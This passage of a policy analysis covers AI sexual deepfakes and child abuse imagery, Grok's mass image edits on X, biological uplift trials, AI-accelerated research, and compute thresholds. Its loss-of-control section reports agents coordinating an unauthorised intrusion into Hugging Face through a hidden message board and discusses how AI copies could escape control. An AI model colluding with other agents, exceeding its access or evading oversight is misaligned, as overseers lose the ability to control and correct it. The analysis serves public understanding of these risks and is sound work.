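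Some of the clearest cases have been in schools. Medeiros and colleagues report that students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have used such tools on classmates since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. Surveys suggest that these are a small fraction of the total. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. That would be more than two million students, far too many to come from 90 schools. One well-known incident can lead hundreds of students to answer yes, so the 15% doesn't measure how many students were victims. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a British survey in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" a sexual deepfake, which may include teenagers who had only seen one.

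The best counts of AI-generated child abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, and girls made up 97% of the children in the illegal images. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% increase over 2024.

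Overall growth was modest, but the number of videos the charity found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. If the yearly totals include videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe category under British law. Better video models probably explain much of the rise in videos, so this is another case in which a new capability made the harm worse once it became cheap.

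AI-generated material is still a small part of what the charity handles. In 2025 it received 491 reports containing such material (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026) out of 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026), or about 0.16%. This is probably an undercount, because analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only when they already know the child in it. No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist yet.

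Medeiros and colleagues report that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate child abuse material. Online services send the centre most of its reports, so the figure shows that many offenders try mainstream services, but it doesn't show what share do.

### Grok on X

The largest known burst of sexual deepfakes came from a closed model, Grok. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and has an account on his social network, X. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same conversation.

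Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 41% of the 4.4 million images it posted. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok posted about three million sexualised images of women, men and children over 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

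The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* helps reconcile the two totals. It found that 53% of a sample of Grok's images, mostly from the last week of December, showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43%, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. None of these estimates shows how many of the people had consented, and some users were probably editing pictures of themselves.

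On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Grok made about 14 times as many images in the next nine days as in the previous nine. The model doesn't seem to have changed that day, so publicity probably caused most of the increase.

On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already opened investigations. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that several countries banned Grok, and the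 European Commission began a formal investigation of X.

The restrictions seem to have worked fairly well on X itself. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Of about 50,000 in which Grok made an image, roughly 3% produced a sexualised image of a real person, usually somebody other than the user. Part of the drop from 41% is because the researchers counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for such an image, but the drop is probably too large for that to be the only reason. They also couldn't see what people did in the private app.

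X could probably have reduced the remaining 3% with little effort. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and closing their accounts would have stopped them, at least until they opened new ones.

### Comparing the routes

| | Adapted open-weight model | Nudification app | Grok on X, early January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known volume | 24,105 images and videos on one board in 41 days | No reliable count | 1.8 million to 3 million images in 9 to 11 days |
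| What the user needs | A suitable computer and some skill, or a skilled helper | A photograph and a small payment | An account on X |
| Who can stop it | Nobody, once copies have spread | The app's operator, app stores and payment companies | The developer, within days |

By the lower estimate, Grok made about 200,000 sexualised images a day, roughly 340 times as many as Cui and colleagues found per day on one 4chan board. That board has only a small part of what people make with open-weight models, and nobody can count the images that stay on private computers. The images also differ in severity, since everything in the 4chan sample was sexually explicit, while many of Grok's pictures showed women in swimwear. A swimwear picture can still do serious harm when it appears under a woman's own post, where her friends and colleagues can see it.

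For sexual deepfakes, reach and default settings seem to matter more than how good the model is or whether people can download it. Neither openness nor capability explains the volume of sexual deepfakes from Grok, since the model was closed and people had been making more explicit images with free software for years. Fontana and colleagues point out that an abuser used to need a tool, a photograph of the target, a private place to generate the image and somewhere to publish it. On X, all of this took one public reply. The feature was also available to everyone by default, and X's owner was promoting it.

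Openness matters more for how long the harm lasts and how bad it can get, because nobody can recall model files once people share them on 4chan. Nor can anyone stop a determined offender from using those files to make material that any mainstream service would try to block.

### Whether removal reduces the harm

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

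Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other forums. For each forum, they combined categories of ordinary pornography into a mix that had followed the same trend as the deepfake category before the two events, and used it to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without those events. One forum had 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more posts of all kinds. On the third, AI-generated posts rose by 103 a week, but posts tagged as fakes or celebrities showed no significant change.

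The study concludes that the activity mostly moved elsewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, because MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years. AI tools were also improving quickly, and a comparison with ordinary pornography wouldn't account for that. On the first forum, the increase began before the House vote. The study is good evidence that the two events didn't stop the growth of sexual deepfakes, but weak evidence that they caused it. It ended in September 2025, before the law's removal rules took effect in May 2026.

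Deleting models from the sites that host them has had mixed results. In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules, and the next day Wang and colleagues saw large numbers of models move to an archive site. Of all the models they identified, 12% were still available after a ban on their original site. Cui and colleagues traced nearly all the sexual models shared on the 4chan board to a single archive, and found that the original hosts had deleted 63% of those models at least once.

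Civitai later banned models of real people altogether. Wang and colleagues, whose data run to May 2026, found only 935 such models across eight sites, compared with 34,439 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. Much of that difference comes from how the two studies searched, but the ban probably made these models harder for casual users to find.

Cutting off payments seems to do less. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research showing that sites and creators find other sources of income, and note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing its card processor.

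Rules also have little effect if platforms ignore complaints. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about similar images got them removed quickly.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the ban also covers general image generators that companies sell without adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. App stores are often the main route to these apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple,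 Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services.

This approach fits the evidence on reach, because it puts pressure on the few companies that connect most users with the tools. It may not cover everything Grok did, because the ban's wording, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), applies to images of a person's "intimate parts" or of "sexually explicit activities", and a picture of a woman in a bikini may show neither. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The ban also covers using such a system, but regulators have no easy way to see what people do with downloaded models at home.

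It is too early to know whether the ban works. Researchers could compare downloads of nudification apps inside and outside the EU before and after 2 December, and check whether 4chan received more requests from people who had lost access to their app.

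## Dangers that would appear first in the strongest systems

Most of the measurable harm from AI so far has come from cheap or ordinary systems, or from attacks that no longer need a frontier model. People who think frontier models matter most can accept this. They argue that some harms require abilities that only the strongest systems have, and that some of those harms would be too large to learn from afterwards. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but that method fails if one accident could kill a large part of humanity or leave the survivors unable to correct the mistake. If they are right, a long record of frauds and deepfakes is weak evidence about the worst dangers.

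The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. If the chance of one had been 5% in each of the four years since ChatGPT came out, the chance of avoiding one in all four would still be about 81%. The record is even weaker evidence if models capable of causing a catastrophe have existed for only a few months, or don't exist yet.

But this reasoning could justify fear of almost any new technology, so it needs positive evidence that the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues aims its makers didn't intend, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is, as further measurements did for an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the risk is more like that of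 nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. Both sides should want evidence that doesn't require a disaster. In biology, researchers can get some by testing what novices can do with a model and a laboratory.

### Trials of biological uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already had. The usual worry about biological weapons is that a model could give a novice the help that once required a trained virologist.

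*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

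Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI group did better at growing cells, though the difference could have been due to chance. It also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have made no difference, but they probably didn't triple the chance of success.

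The trial was too small to show much more. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a 4.16-fold improvement measured as an odds ratio, while their accuracy rose about 3.5-fold.

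| Task | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing the three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All computer-based tasks (*LLM Novice Uplift*) | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Virology questions (*LLM Novice Uplift*) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions about human pathogens (*LLM Novice Uplift*) | 10.4% | 41.3% |

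A more recent but much smaller trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared a new model called Beam with the open-weight Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion, because the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also can't show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search.

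### Whether hands-on skill is the bottleneck

The laboratory results support the view that materials and practical skill are the real obstacles. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention, and 94% of participants still failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

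Researchers at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, have two replies. First, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" for abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. An unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They say the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, inexperience would delay a determined person but not stop them.

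The second reply is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at RAND, a research institute, re-examined the participants' chat logs and notebooks for one of the three core tasks, which starts with planning on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate in the lab may have been as high as 41%.

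Those 29 people may also have been more careful or talented than the others, in which case better advice would have helped the rest less. But if all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. They would still have faced the other core tasks, and they had a laboratory that someone else had paid for.

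Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The low uplift in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of that size with newer ones. OpenAI has started to test whether a model could take over some of the laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out handling errors and contaminated samples, so even a perfect score would not fully show whether the model could do the work in a real laboratory.

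Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. In September, Anthropic reported five cases of risky biological research with Claude, all involving scientists (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the chats.

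### How a biological danger spreads

The level of capability a model needs to help a novice make a dangerous virus doesn't rise when better models come out. The first model to reach that level will probably be a frontier model, because the task requires both broad knowledge and long planning. Downloadable models generally trail frontier models by about six to ten months on harder tests. If the same lag applied to biology and a frontier model reached that level in January 2027, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download between July and November of that year.

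Something like this has already happened with the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. They were the best available in mid-2025, and by June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 had the general ability of a closed model from December 2025. Whatever uplift the older models gave is therefore probably available to anyone with a suitable server. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. (CAISI measured willingness to answer and didn't check whether the answers were correct.)

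The choice of Kimi K3 as the baseline for Beam shows how this spread affects later decisions. If a model that nobody can withdraw already gives a dangerous answer, releasing another model that gives the same answer adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for any single release, but if each developer accepts a model slightly more helpful with dangerous requests than the last, the total risk can grow a lot without anyone making an obviously reckless decision.

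Specialised biology models fit the frontier pattern less well. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and many are small and open, so people who monitor only the largest general models would miss them. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released openly in 2025, has 40 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GLM-5.3. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* reports that experts consider tools for designing proteins and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) especially high-risk, because they might help someone make a pathogen more contagious or deadly.

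These tools are hard to use without training, which provides some protection, but language models could weaken that protection by operating the tools for people who don't understand them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already beaten the median expert on some computer-based design tasks. The most worrying combination may therefore be a frontier model using a small open one.

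### Loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing something they don't want. To escape control, a system would have to outwit the people watching it, who can shut off its computers and use other AI systems to look for it, so a weak model would probably fail, while a much stronger one might not.

Developers also test the strongest models and use them for research before release, often giving them access to internal systems. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased prototype. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated that attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 700 agents isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation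 of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). People regained control and the damage was limited, but the loss of control was real, and it took hacking skill that few models had at the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI is mainly the job of people and organisations, and expect it to become a growing part of ordinary work. Sceptics who share that view can read the same case as OpenAI running a dangerous test without adequate containment, for which the remedy is better security. A company could just as easily lose control of a mediocre system by giving it authority over payments or hospital equipment and not checking what it does. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, similarly argues that the most serious risks of misuse tend to arise where many connected actors operate under patchy regulation, rather than in the most advanced technology.

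Many failures of AI agents seem to begin with carelessness, but the system's ability affects how far they go. A mediocre agent with access to a company's payments can lose a lot of money before someone notices and switches it off, but it is unlikely to find an unknown software flaw, copy itself to another company's servers and hide there. Better security reduces both dangers, but people may find it harder to secure a system that understands the security better than they do.

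*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses chess to question how long human oversight will remain useful. From 1998, the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, adding a person no longer helped. The comparison is imperfect, because an overseer who can shut a system down doesn't have to outperform it, but they do have to be able to tell when something is wrong.

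### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important capability for the frontier view may be AI research. If a model helps its developer build a better model, which helps build the next one, the leading developer's progress could keep accelerating.

METR spent 11 weeks looking for signs that AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says the evidence Anthropic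 redacted often had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might remain unsure.

Outsiders can't easily tell from released models whether AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

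A doubling of progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If each normally supplies half and the growth in computation doesn't change, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Researchers also need computation to run experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour:

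speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour)

Tripling the rate at which algorithms improve would then take nine times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms, which takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her figure and gives the model some support. But people are often poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation fails if METR's estimate of the overall acceleration is wrong.

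Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

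METR's findings led several forecasters at the AI Futures Project to expect powerful AI sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such AI researchers would rather keep them than a team of the best human ones. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

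Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from their main model, limited to simulated futures that match METR's estimate. Even the simplest method, which assumes no further acceleration, predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. But the METR assessment was their biggest source of evidence, so the forecasts don't independently confirm it. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish why they had been wrong. Their error could mean that progress is faster than experts thought, or that experts still don't have a reliable model of it.

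According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Such a short forecast will soon be easier to judge than most claims about catastrophe, though a year without a takeover wouldn't prove there had been no danger.

### What a self-reinforcing lead would do to the lag

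If AI speeds up only the leader's research, cheap models would stop catching up in the usual way. The table shows where an open-weight developer would stand after a year if it started six months behind and kept improving at the old pace.

| The leader's pace | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 6 months | 6 months |
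| Doubles at once | 9 months | 18 months |
| Doubles at once, and again after six months | 9 months | 30 months |

The middle column is the lag that testers usually report. It is nine months in both of the lower rows, although the follower needs a year longer to catch up in one than in the other. The published lag could therefore grow only slightly while the leader pulled far ahead. It would be even smaller if the leader kept its best models private, because testers compare released ones. The recent finding that the lag in hacking has "broadly held" is only weak evidence against a growing lead.

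Followers may accelerate too. Open-weight developers can use AI in their own research, and each new open-weight model gives them a better assistant. If they get the leader's speed-up six months after the leader does, they stay six months behind, although developers would then make more progress in six months than they used to. The lead would grow in months only if followers lacked something the leader had, such as enough computing power or secret methods. They also can't distil a model they can't access. Theft could close much of the gap, and Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and perhaps the weights.

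### Whether cheap copies could escape control too

If a frontier model becomes able to escape human control, an open-weight model may later gain the same ability. Whether the open-weight model is as dangerous depends on what that ability is measured against.

A model might need only a fixed level of ability to escape human control, such as being able to break into ordinary servers, earn money and keep copies of itself running. If so, the danger would spread as biological uplift does. A leading laboratory that controlled its own model perfectly would only delay the danger by the months it took somebody else to run a similar model less carefully. The number of operators would then matter a great deal. If a careful laboratory had a 1% chance of losing control of its model in a year, and each of 1,000 operators of a downloadable copy had a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one of those operators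 lost control would be about 63%.

Escape might instead depend on being stronger than the systems that people use for defence. By the time an open-weight copy appeared, there would then be better models to find and stop it, provided those were themselves under control. The copy would probably have less computing power as well. In the first of his two posts, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as ordinary users do. That extra computing power makes a model more dangerous inside a leading laboratory than on a rented server.

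Some harms may depend on a model's absolute ability, and others on its ability relative to other systems. An escaped copy might damage a hospital's old computers but have no chance of seizing power from a government with much stronger AI. For the largest dangers, the first system to reach the necessary level probably matters most, because nothing stronger exists to oppose it. Later copies would matter more for smaller disasters, and for large ones that are hard to stop once they start, such as a pandemic. If a model needs only a fixed level of ability to escape, a laboratory that learns to control its own model must also share the method before the copies arrive, and the people who run the copies must use it.

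## Rules and safeguards placed on models

Governments have mostly written AI rules for the companies that train large models, because those companies are few and easy to find. These rules can work well for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but they have less effect on a model people have already downloaded, and usually none on the software in a drone.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Its main attraction is that developers can estimate the number before they start. For a language model it is roughly

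operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A developer might try to stay under the threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that this may not work, because regulators can also classify a model by its benchmark scores.

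American compute thresholds have been higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also uses 10²⁶. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

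Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The number of operations used to train a model doesn't show what it can do, or whether its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. Even among models with under 13 billion parameters, the best score on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or look things up, which adds little or nothing to the count. Neither the White House nor the EU had justified its choice of threshold. At least one biology model had already exceeded the 10²³ threshold sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

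*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds, but as one tool among many, to use alongside capability tests. As a rough filter, a threshold can still save regulators a lot of work, provided that the dangerous models are above it.

That became harder to assume in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, these included models that set performance records. The discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the count includes reinforcement learning and that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may therefore still cover the strongest models but miss others that are nearly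 as strong.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most companies'. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that such a threshold would burden smaller companies and is about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). His comparison assumes that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOPs, but most of Anthropic's use less. Limiting the rule to large developers would address much of his concern about smaller ones.

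Any fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. If algorithms keep making training about 2.5 times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two and a half years. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators could have far more models to check and still miss some that are as capable as today's best.

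Hooker suggests a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentile of new models. This would work well for rules aimed at the most advanced models, which it would always cover, but poorly for rules aimed at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid would fall below the threshold once enough stronger models existed, even though it would be just as useful to the novice.

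No plausible training-compute threshold would cover the vision model in an attack drone. Suppose the model uses 10 billion operations to process one video frame, training takes three times as many per frame, and the developer trains it on 5 million frames, 100 times each. The total is 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The table compares this with the legal thresholds, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100.

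| | Training operations | Chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone vision model (invented figures) | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 for about 10 hours |
| 2023 US line for biology models | 10²³ | 29 for 100 days |
| EU line | 10²⁵ | 2,900 for 100 days |
| California line | 10²⁶ | 29,000 for 100 days |

The vision model used an estimated amount of computation less than 1/600,000 of the EU's threshold, so even a large error in the estimate wouldn't change the conclusion. A threshold low enough to cover the model would also cover a huge number of harmless image classifiers. Using more computation wouldn't bring the drone under the EU's rule, because the threshold applies only to general-purpose models and the Act exempts purely military systems. Hooker found that notable image generators also take far less computation than language models, so computation thresholds are a poor way to deal with sexual deepfakes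 too.

### Testing before release and staged access

Testing a model directly avoids having to guess its abilities from its training. In 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk. According to The Next Web, the framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models yet. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) thought that White House vetting before wide release could in effect slow the whole frontier.

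Leaving out open-weight models seems backwards in one respect, because tests can prevent harm from these models only before release. If testers find a problem in a closed model after its release, the developer can still patch or withdraw it. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both companies can respond. Z.ai published no safety framework for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, despite the model's hacking ability. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI has said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

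A practical reason for the omission is that the US government has little power over the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models. American and British testers can usually examine those models only after their public release.

Staged access goes further than testing by giving a model to trusted users first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. It can give defenders a head start, but only until another developer releases a similar model. Neither testing nor staged access would necessarily have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI hadn't released. Rules would have to cover how developers use models internally to prevent accidents like that one.

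### OpenAI's proposed stopping point

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

His main measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and that the loss was about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

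A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on computation because loss falls when algorithms improve. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers loss a much better measure than computation alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

Kaplan objects mainly that the limit would apply only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the later o3 reached 149 from a similar starting point. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Loss can also exaggerate progress.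 Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than in the preceding years, without a matching acceleration in measured capabilities.

Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't name one.

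They worry more about what happens when a limit ends. If algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient during a one-year limit, a company could use the whole improvement in its next training run, and a thief could use it sooner. They still support the proposal because a delay gives people time to prepare and a weak standard can become a better one. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with outside evaluators working inside the companies.

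All these proposals target frontier models, and none would directly restrain cheap ones. If the leading companies stopped and an open-weight developer six months behind kept going at its old pace, the developer would catch up in about six months. The limit would then have delayed new capabilities without keeping existing ones scarce. Followers that depend on distilling or copying frontier models would slow down too, but nobody knows by how much.

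### Keeping capabilities from spreading

Nonproliferation aims to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out perhaps the fullest version of this approach for AI. They want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments keep enriched uranium from them. They divide this work into three parts.

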